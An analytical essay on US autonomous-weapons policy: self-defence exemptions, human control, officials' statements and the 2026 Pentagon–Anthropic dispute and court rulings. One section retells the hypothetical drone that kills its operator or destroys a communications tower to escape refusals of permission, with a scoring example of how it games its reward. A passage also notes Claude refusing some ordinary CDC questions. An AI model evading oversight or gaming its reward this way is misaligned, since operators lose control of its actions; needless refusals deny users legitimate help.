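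Rules of engagement can also forbid a crew to fire a weapon that is exempt from senior review. A Patriot battery guarding a base from missiles would need no such review under today's directive, but its crew would still have to obey an order not to fire without permission, like the one the Air Force gave in 2003.

Under international law, a country may use force against another in self-defence. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", and the response must be necessary and proportionate. Governments disagree about how serious an attack must be. The International Court of Justice has distinguished the gravest uses of force, which count as armed attacks, from lesser ones. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. It is therefore open to dispute whether the shooting down of one uncrewed drone justifies a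 strike on another country's launchers.

This question arose in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian sites in response but called off the attack, saying the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. A drone that struck the launcher by itself would have responded before any political leader could consider the decision.

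Once two countries are at war, soldiers do not need to justify each shot as self-defence. Under the law of war, they may attack an enemy launcher and its crew before it has fired, subject to the rules that protect civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Using a drone that selects the launcher's crew by itself could therefore be lawful and still need senior review under the policy. A ship's gun may need no such review, but the ship's commander could still break the law by leaving it in automatic mode near a busy civilian air route without taking precautions.

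## Do the reasons for treating self-defence differently hold?

Under US policy, a supervised weapon that only intercepts attacks can skip the senior review that a weapon hunting for targets must pass. Horowitz gives the practical reason that weapons protecting bases and ships have existed for decades, and the Pentagon's ordinary checks are enough to make them safe. The law of war, however, is no more lenient towards defence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that a 1977 treaty counts violence against an enemy as an attack "whether in offence or in defence". The same rules on sparing civilians therefore apply to a gun that fires by itself to protect a ship and to a drone that hunts tanks.

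The exemption for self-defence therefore needs some other justification. Of the five possible arguments, two apply specifically to defence, namely that it requires speed and that the threat is already evident. The other three are that the targets are objects, the area is limited and a person supervises the weapon, and these would also support exempting some attacks.

### Humans are too slow

A missile may arrive before anyone can examine it and approve a shot, and if nobody fires in time, people die. Crews should therefore be able to let a computer fire. This argument is convincing for a missile that reaches a ship 31 seconds after crossing the horizon.

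The argument that an attack can overwhelm human judgment is less convincing for large numbers of slow targets. If one operator has time to examine 20 slow drones on their way to a base, five operators could examine 100, so the argument depends partly on how many operators the military puts there. One objection is that five operators on each of three daily shifts would mean 15 trained people at every site, which few armies could afford. But this is an argument about cost, and an attacker with hundreds of drones could also use it to justify letting them strike without human approval.

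The need for speed must also come from the threat, not the choice of weapon. The ICRC argues that a commander who chooses a weapon too fast for anyone to stop cannot use its speed to excuse skipping precautions. If a slower weapon would work and would let a person intervene to protect civilians, the law may require the commander to use it.

So far, crews have used automatic fire mainly in emergencies. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls the Phalanx gun and switches it to automatic mode when there are more threats than a human can track. If armies sent drone swarms along a whole front every day, there might always be too many threats to track, and crews could leave their defences in automatic mode for weeks. An operator would still have decided to switch the gun on, which Horowitz counts as human judgment, but would have done so long before most of the targets appeared.

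Soldiers under constant drone attack would reasonably argue that without automatic fire, the drones will hit them. Where no civilian aircraft fly, automatic fire at small drones may be safe enough. The main danger would then be to friendly aircraft, as it was in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot some down.

### The targets are objects

The Navy engineer John Canning based a 2006 plan on this argument. In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, he wrote that requiring a person to approve each shot had in effect "welded" an operator to every armed drone, which made large numbers of drones too expensive and too slow. Under his plan, a drone would find and destroy enemy weapons by itself. To attack a person, an operator would take over by remote control, using a setting Canning called "Dial-a-Level". The drone might first warn enemies or use non-lethal force, so that they could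 drop their weapons and live.

Canning proposed that machines could attack weapons but not the soldiers using them, which he compared to targeting the bow and arrow but not the archer. The argument assumes that software can recognise a weapon more reliably than it can recognise a hostile person, and that destroying a weapon need not kill anyone.

Even if both are true, they don't support a special rule for defence. Canning's precedents included Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot, but also the Tomahawk anti-ship missile and CAPTOR, a naval mine that detected submarines by sound and launched a torpedo at them. Tomahawk and CAPTOR were offensive weapons. If a machine may choose an object as its target, a drone should be allowed to hunt radars just as a gun is allowed to stop missiles.

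The second premise is often false. Canning acknowledged that people might die "as a secondary consequence" of an attack on a weapon. That phrase may fairly describe the death of a soldier standing near a radar, but it fits poorly for the crew of a torpedoed submarine. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, quotes the ICRC's observation that weapons aimed at objects can kill the people inside buildings, vehicles, ships and aircraft.

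The restriction was also Canning's choice, not a legal duty. He quoted an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that in many situations US forces could target either a gun or the person holding it, and that "legally there's no difference".

The first premise is stronger. The ICRC explains that tanks, warships and fighter jets are military by nature, so they will very probably still be lawful targets when the weapon strikes. But a person's status can change in seconds, and a sensor may not be able to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it. Still, a tank's outline does not show whether its crew is wounded or trying to surrender.

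The premise also fails for everyday equipment. A utility truck that soldiers have taken over looks like one carrying fleeing civilians, so the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The Pentagon's term "materiel" is broader and appears to include an army's ordinary trucks.

### The area and duration are bounded

A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit. According to the ICRC, the commander must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area while it is active. This is easier when the area is small and the time is short, and many defensive weapons stay in one place.

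A Phalanx gun with a range of 1.5 km covers about 7 km². A loitering munition that flies at 100 km/h for an hour could strike anywhere within 100 km of its launch point, an area of about 31,000 km², which is more than 4,000 times as large.

But engineers can confine an attacking drone too, for example to a 10 km square for one hour. Defensive weapons also don't always strike close to what they protect. The missiles from the Vincennes hit the Iranian airliner eight nautical miles away, in a civilian air corridor. And when an armed drone defends itself, the area it defends moves with it. If it may shoot at threats within 10 km, it covers about 314 km² while it circles over one point, but about 6,300 km² during a straight 300 km flight.

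The good record of fixed defences may therefore not predict how drones will perform. The ICRC notes that armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. A drone over enemy territory may operate where civilians are present and no barriers keep them away.

Article 36 warns that when an area is cleared of people, anyone who remains may have to prove that they are not a target, even though the law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. The ICRC still wants to restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians, so critics of these weapons do not entirely agree on the remedy.

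### The threat has already shown itself

An attacker shows that it is hostile by attacking. A weapon that only responds to attacks therefore does not need to identify who is hostile, which is the hardest part of choosing a target.

Identifying a threat by how it moves works well for a mortar shell falling towards a base, since nothing harmless moves like one. It works less well for aircraft, because radar measures speed and direction, not intentions. A friendly jet returning to its carrier flies towards the fleet, as an enemy missile does. In 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a Tornado jet that had not attacked anyone.

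The argument for automated self-defence can also extend to attacks on people. Canning listed two kinds of active defence for armed drones, stopping the incoming fire and destroying its source. Under the second he wrote "Hostile intent is already established" and "Kill the source". If a soldier has fired a rocket-propelled grenade at the drone, that may mean killing the soldier, a decision Canning's own rule reserved for a human.

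Much of the necessary technology exists. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, describes a radar that traces a shell back to the mortar that fired it, and a microphone system that locates gunfire in less than a second. US officials presented these as ways to avoid shooting at the wrong place, and they may well be. But they locate only the weapon and cannot detect whether civilians are beside it.

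A drone sent into enemy airspace creates the threat it then responds to. If it may destroy whatever fires at it, a commander could use drones as bait to clear an entire air defence network without ordering an attack. Each drone would be responding to real enemy fire, but it would have been sent to attack. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's exemption for defending drones covers this use. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption had made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, a four-legged robot.

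A drone has no crew to save, either. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that one advantage of robots is that they do not need to protect themselves. A frightened soldier may shoot first, but a robot can hold its fire when the situation is unclear, even if it is destroyed as a result. Arkin made this point in favour of autonomous weapons, ten years before the Pentagon exempted weapons that defend drones, but it counts against that exemption. The United States paper also observes that troops who must return fire at once have less time to take precautions for civilians, which is another reason against the exemption.

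Commanders can reply that soldiers may depend on a drone for warning, and that an air force cannot accept losing every drone it sends. Shooting down an incoming missile puts few people at risk, so these are good reasons to let a drone do it. They are much weaker reasons for letting the drone choose to strike a launcher with people around it.

### A supervisor can stop the weapon

An automatic weapon may be almost as safe as one that waits for approval if a person watches it and can stop it to correct its mistakes. To do that, the supervisor has to notice the mistake, have time to act and be willing to overrule the computer.

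Suppose a defensive system engages a new target every four seconds, and its supervisor needs ten seconds to judge whether a target is hostile. By the time the supervisor decides that the first engagement was a mistake, the system has begun two more. The supervisor can still prevent a fourth but may be too late to stop the first three. The supervisor's display may also use the same faulty radar data as the computer, as it did when the Patriot crews trusted a false missile track.

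Supervision is still useful. It can prevent a second accident after the first, and it works better against slow targets. The ICRC reports that a human supervises almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time, and it wants designers to keep it that way. If two automatic weapons would both work, the law may require a commander to choose the one that a person can stop quickly.

However, human supervision is a weak reason to favour defence, because a person watching a drone that hunts tanks usually has longer to step in than a ship's crew under attack. If effective supervision mattered most, some attack systems would deserve an exemption more than some defensive ones.

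Human approval does not prevent mistakes either, as the Vincennes case showed. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. If a machine made half as many of these errors and introduced no new ones, civilian casualties would fall by about a quarter. But the Afghan figures cover only human errors, so they do not establish that a machine would do better.

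### Could automatic defence start or widen a war?

The United Nations and the ICRC fear that autonomous weapons will make war more likely. Leaders may be more willing to fight if they believe that fewer of their soldiers and fewer civilians will die, according to the joint appeal described in Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Automatic weapons on opposing sides might also react to each other in unforeseen ways.

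In a paper for the UN talks, US officials said that defences can have the opposite effect. They gave the example of C-RAM, a land-based version of Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. If it stops an attack on a base, they argued, commanders have more time to consider their response.

Each side is probably right about a different kind of weapon. Shooting down a shell normally kills nobody, and it relieves commanders of the pressure to retaliate at once. Striking the launcher may kill soldiers on another country's territory before any politician hears about it. A launcher and a drone 40 km apart could exchange missiles in little more than two minutes. An automatic system that only intercepts is therefore easier to justify than one that strikes back, even if both are responding to the same attack.

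### Three positions

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch would divide autonomous weapons mainly by target. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration and surroundings, and require effective supervision. Most states already make a similar distinction for land mines, banning those that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles.

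Human Rights Watch accepts that the Pentagon's exemption for intercepting attacks "may be legitimate". But it objects that the department distinguishes people from objects mainly by loosening the rules for objects, while still letting officials approve autonomous weapons that target people. It wants a ban on those weapons and on any that work without meaningful human control. Article 36 also wants to ban weapons that target people, but considers that ban insufficient because many of the same objections apply to attacks on objects.

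Horowitz defends the present policy as a way to direct scrutiny where officials need it, which does not require defence to be morally better than attack. Only unfamiliar weapons get the extra review, but an accountable commander authorises the use of familiar ones too. Horowitz thinks software could more easily learn to hit ships and planes than to judge whether a particular person is a combatant, and can imagine a future drone with authority to hunt enemy bombers. An autonomous tank would be harder because it would meet many different situations.

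The operating record of automated defences is a better argument for the exemption than most of the five, but it applies better to ships and bases than to drones. Phalanx has been in service since 1980. The Pentagon also exempted weapons that choose targets to protect a drone, although they have no comparable public record.

A third group holds that an autonomous attack needs no special ban if it is lawful. Arkin argues that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because they would not act out of fear, anger or revenge. If they did, there might even be a moral duty to use them. His proposal allows attacks on people, since the missions he has suggested include room clearing, countersniper work and guarding a perimeter. But he would limit robots to such narrow tasks, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

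US diplomats have argued similarly at the UN. In a 2017 working paper, the United States called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons. Its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the possible uses of autonomy, attacking specific targets that the commander did not know about when switching the weapon on. In 2018 US officials urged other countries not to "stigmatize or ban" the technology. However, much of their evidence came from guided bombs and missiles sent against targets that people had chosen. It shows that guidance can save civilians, but not that software chooses targets well.

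The positions differ most when the target is a person.

| Case | ICRC and Human Rights Watch | Present US policy | Arkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervised gun shoots down a missile | Allow, with limits | Ordinary checks | Allow if lawful |
| A supervised drone hunts radars far from civilians | Allow, with strict limits | Senior review | Allow if it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers |
| A drone selects and fires on soldiers | Ban | Senior review | Allow in narrow missions, on the same condition |

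### Which disagreements are about facts?

Tests could settle some of the dispute. Engineers can measure how often software mistakes a bus for a tank, and how often soldiers looking at the same images make the same mistake. The military can insert false targets into exercises and count how many of the mistaken attacks a supervisor stops in time. The results would not carry over perfectly to a war, in which the enemy tries to fool both people and machines, but they would be better evidence than either side's expectations. The effect on crises is also a factual question, though much harder to test safely.

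Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the test results. Article 36 distinguishes between targeting the wrong people and "targeting people wrongly". Better software could reduce the first problem but not the second, which is that nobody considers the victim as an individual before the weapon fires. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Sparrow accepts that autonomous targeting in restricted settings is easier to defend than critics have admitted, but still considers it wrong for reasons that do not depend on how many people die.

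If a drone wrongly attacked five of every 1,000 people it examined, and soldiers wrongly attacked ten, Arkin would see five lives saved and possibly a duty to use the drone. Sparrow could accept the same figures and still object to using it.

The acceptable level of danger to bystanders is also a question of values. Many people would let a ship's crew fire on an unidentified aircraft, at some risk to bystanders, when 300 sailors might die, but fewer would accept the same risk to save a drone with no one aboard, however accurate its software.

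## What have officials said about human control, and does it match the policy?

Several senior US officials have promised more human control over lethal force than Directive 3000.09 requires. In 2016 and 2017, Pentagon leaders said machines would not decide whether to kill. By 2023, officials more often promised that a human would be responsible for any use of force, which is closer to the policy. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products. His department blacklisted one supplier, Anthropic, after it refused to allow its software in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

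If a commander sends a drone to attack any tank in a 10 km square and it hits one an hour later, the commander is responsible for the strike, which may well be lawful. But nobody approved the attack on that particular tank. Such a strike would break an official's promise of human approval but not a promise of human responsibility.

### Promises from 2016 to 2024

| Official | What the official offered | Exception or limit | Compared with the directive |
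|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Work, March 2016 | Machines will not decide to kill | Tasks too fast for humans; a rival that automates first | Stricter |
| Ashton Carter, September 2016 | No true autonomy in the use of force | None stated | Stricter, if taken literally |
| Paul Selva, July 2017 | Robots should not decide whether to take a human life | None stated | Stricter |
| Scott Jobe, November 2022 | No drones that "just start shooting things" | "Right now" | Stricter, for the time being |
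| Kathleen Hicks, 2023 | A human is always responsible | None stated | About the same |
| Frank Kendall, 2023–24 | Human oversight, without a decision on every shot | Enemies will not wait for human decisions | About the same |
| David Allvin, December 2024 | A preference for teams of humans and machines | A personal belief | No clear promise |

Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, said at a Washington Post event that the Pentagon would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than a person can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. The directive already treats both leniently, since it does not apply to cyber weapons and exempts some jammers from senior review. But Work added that a competitor might be more willing to hand decisions to machines, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete, so the limit he described could change.

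Carter's statement is hard to reconcile with the directive he signed as deputy secretary in 2012, which lets officials approve autonomous weapons. Phalanx guns and Patriot batteries could already select and fire at targets by themselves. He may have meant that a person always decides to switch such weapons on. That would be accurate, but it would also be true of a drone that finds and attacks tanks without a link to its operator.

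Air Force General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate hearing that he opposed letting machines decide to attack people. His objection did not cover machines that attack missiles or empty vehicles. He made no exception for cases where an enemy automates first, though he said the United States should study such weapons to find their weaknesses. The policy is less strict because it lets officials approve a weapon that selects people as targets. Under the 2023 text, the vice chairman is one of three officials who must approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding, so one who shared Selva's view could block it, but a successor might not share that view.

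Major General Jobe, who led planning for future aircraft at the Air Force's combat command, made a more limited promise. According to The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*, he told reporters that he saw no path "right now" to an autonomous capability that was effective in war and respected American values and the law of armed conflict. Better software could change that judgment because it is about the technology.

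Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the 2023 directive, chose her words more carefully than Carter had. Her statement that a human is always responsible for the use of force does not mean that a human selects each target, though listeners could easily take it that way.

Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, rejected the idea that a human should have to approve every shot. He told The New York Times in 2023 that an air force that insisted on a human making each decision would lose to one that did not. In May 2024, after flying in an F-16 controlled by AI, he said he would trust it to decide whether to launch weapons, though he also said there would always be human oversight. Kendall described what the directive allows more plainly than the other officials in the table.

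At a defence conference on 7 December 2024, Allvin, the Air Force's chief of staff, answered a question about Elon Musk's view that crewed fighters are obsolete. He said it was "my own belief" that the future lay in effective human-machine teams, and suggested that an all-autonomous force would make war "too easy". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See 'Human-Machine Teams'—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower* summarised his view as a warning that it is better to have a human in the loop, but his quoted words are less definite. A drone that chose its own targets could still be part of a team with a crewed jet. A test pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Jackson, told the magazine that a human had to be "responsible, ultimately" when lives were at stake, the same standard as Hicks's.

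None of these officials explained how the promise applied to automatic defences, which the directive specifically exempts. The statements that machines would never decide to kill are therefore inaccurate even for weapons the United States already had, such as Patriot in automatic mode.

Human approval also means less when decisions come quickly. In a sworn declaration, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that US forces had used AI to help send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. That averages about one target every three minutes. Many people can review targets at the same time, so the rate does not show how carefully anyone reviewed them. David Deptula, who presented the Air Force's 2009 drone plan and has since retired, told the site that the standard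 that matters is whether commanders keep "appropriate" human judgment, repeating the directive's phrase.

### The drone that supposedly killed its operator

In 2023, news sites and social media spread a story that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The drone and operator were imaginary, and the Air Force said that no such simulation had taken place.

The story came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI testing and operations, who spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May. In the society's account, a drone was assigned to find and destroy missile sites, and a human gave or refused final permission to attack. The drone's software had learned to favour destroying the sites, so it killed the operator who kept refusing permission. When engineers trained it with a points penalty for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications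 tower instead.

On 2 June, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek called this "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", Air Force Times reported. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had "never run that experiment", but he still considered the outcome plausible.

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and the operator forbids three of the attacks. A drone that obeys scores 70, while one that kills the operator and then destroys all ten sites scores 100. If engineers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, that plan scores only 50, which is less than the score for obeying. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, so a drone that does that and then destroys all ten sites still scores 100. Software that pursues the highest score would find this option if it could plan far enough ahead.

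The story works only if the drone is allowed to attack when it receives no reply. If it needed approval to fire, destroying the tower would leave it unable to attack anything. Hamilton's imaginary operator was supposed to approve each strike, but the drone could attack without a reply, as it could with a human on the loop, who can only object. The story is a fair warning about how to design drones for when they lose contact with their operators, but it is not evidence that the US military had built or tested a drone that strikes without permission.

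Air Force Times also cited an early 2022 interview in which Deborah Lee James, a former Secretary of the Air Force, doubted that the service would let an autonomous system switch targets by itself if people would die as a result. James had already left office and was making a prediction.

### The order to accept "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth sent senior leaders and commanders a memo setting out a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every one of the department's contracts for AI services.

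Such a clause sets a lower standard than the directive. Fielding a drone that selects and attacks enemy soldiers by itself might be lawful in war, but the directive would still require senior review first. Hegseth's order limited what suppliers could forbid but did not repeal the directive, which commanders still had to obey.

However, the order made the directive more important. If suppliers are not allowed to set their own limits, the department's policy becomes the main restraint on autonomous weapons beyond the law, and the department can rewrite that policy without asking Congress. Arms Control Today read the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Five months later, the President ordered the department to update the directive.

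### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model (software that can write text, analyse information and operate other programs). US defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while these limits were in place.

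In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to remove most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He began by stressing that the company wanted to help defend the United States and had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

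Amodei's objection was that current AI models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical.

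This limit was stricter than US policy, which lets officials approve a weapon that works without any human supervision. But the limit applied to only one company's product, and only while the technology was unreliable. Jobe had given much the same reason in 2022 for not fielding such drones. Amodei's definition seems to exclude weapons that a person supervises and can stop, such as a Patriot battery in automatic mode, although the shorter phrase in the company's terms, "lethal autonomous warfare", is less clear.

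Hegseth objected to Anthropic setting the limit, accusing it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei had already written on 26 February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never tried to restrict its technology case by case.

Each side had a reasonable argument. A commander who depends on a supplier's software needs to know before a battle what it may do, and voters did not elect Anthropic. But a manufacturer may ordinarily warn that a product is unsafe for some purpose and decline to sell it for that purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Accepting that offer would have given the Pentagon its unrestricted software and let Anthropic keep its limits.

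Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave another reason for wanting a different partner. He considered Anthropic's restrictions an irrational obstacle as the military gave more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles to compete with China, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic, an Indiana newspaper. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy, depending on the risk. His view matters more than most because his office is one of those that must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. He did not say the Pentagon had decided to field drones that strike without human approval.

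### Did officials argue from missile defence?

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how the company answered a question on missile defence. In early December 2025, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and its AI could stop them. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that sources familiar with the company's view instead described Anthropic making an offer concerning missile defence.

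The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report in which a defence official said that the question concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile and dated the meeting to January. But Michael placed a similar exchange on 4 December in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to make an exception to one of its limits.

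Anthropic said "every iteration" of its proposed contract language would have let its models support missile defence, according to NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*. A person familiar with the talks told NBC that the company offered changes in December to allow wide use in missile and cyber defence.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A call to Anthropic would be necessary only for something the contract prohibited, so if the contract expressly allowed missile defence, nobody would need to call during an attack. The leaders may have described that rule for exceptions in general, and Michael may have applied it to missiles. Without a recording or full minutes, outsiders cannot tell who remembers the conversation correctly.

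Missile defence was also a poor test of the disagreement, because it is the easiest use of autonomy to justify. A company could allow Claude to help intercept missiles and still forbid it to choose which soldiers a drone attacks.

Michael linked the argument to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence programme, which would put US weapons in space. Golden Dome might not qualify for the directive's self-defence exemption, because a shield over a whole country is hard to call "local" defence. Interceptors that chose their own targets might therefore need senior review.

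### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it needs for national defence.

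Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military into obeying the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

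The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. That same morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here".

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and criticised the department in the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in an operation. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the Pentagon that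 the company did not object to that use.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, temporarily blocked the blacklisting in March, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. On 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused the law on supply chain risks.

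Lin's reasoning depended heavily on how the software works. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot see the military's questions, change the model or switch it off. To provide an update, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before use. The restrictions on autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

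Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat. In the spring, officials were still discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, with the company, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly begun using the model. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, but she stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

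Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at a think tank allied with the administration, had filed a brief on the government's side in the other case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that courts may review national security decisions but objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

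The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because Hegseth had also used a 2018 law on supply chain security. In April, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the panel also said a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the designation, according to the ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

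At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September both ruled for the Pentagon in a two-to-one decision. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

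The two rulings partly concern different dangers. Lin was right that a company cannot switch off a delivered model during a battle if it has no access to it. But Katsas was concerned with how Anthropic might design Claude, and a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused to answer some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. The Pentagon's tests should catch open refusals like these. They would be less likely to catch a hidden flaw, but that is true of every supplier's model, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic had planned one.

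The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it because the court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

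Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, not whether an autonomous strike is lawful or whether AI is reliable enough to carry one out.

### What other AI companies accepted

Scientific American reported that by early 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

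OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's blacklisting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, including with autonomous weapons. That principle is closer to Hicks's promise and the directive than to Anthropic's limit, because a person can be responsible for an autonomous strike without approving it. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business Anthropic was losing.

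In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The White House did not describe the terms of the agreements. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, all eight allow any lawful use of the companies' software. Such a clause would not prove that any of the software controls a weapon, since it also covers translating documents and planning supplies.

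### When the government may end a contract

In June 2026 President Trump issued NSPM-11, which directs the Pentagon and other national security agencies to ensure that companies cannot, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations described this as a ban on "kill switches" and linked it to the dispute with Anthropic.

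Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. This includes work as a subcontractor, and Anthropic often supplied Claude through other companies. An agency can end a contract for default, by claiming the supplier broke it, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Trump did not specify how many incidents make a pattern.

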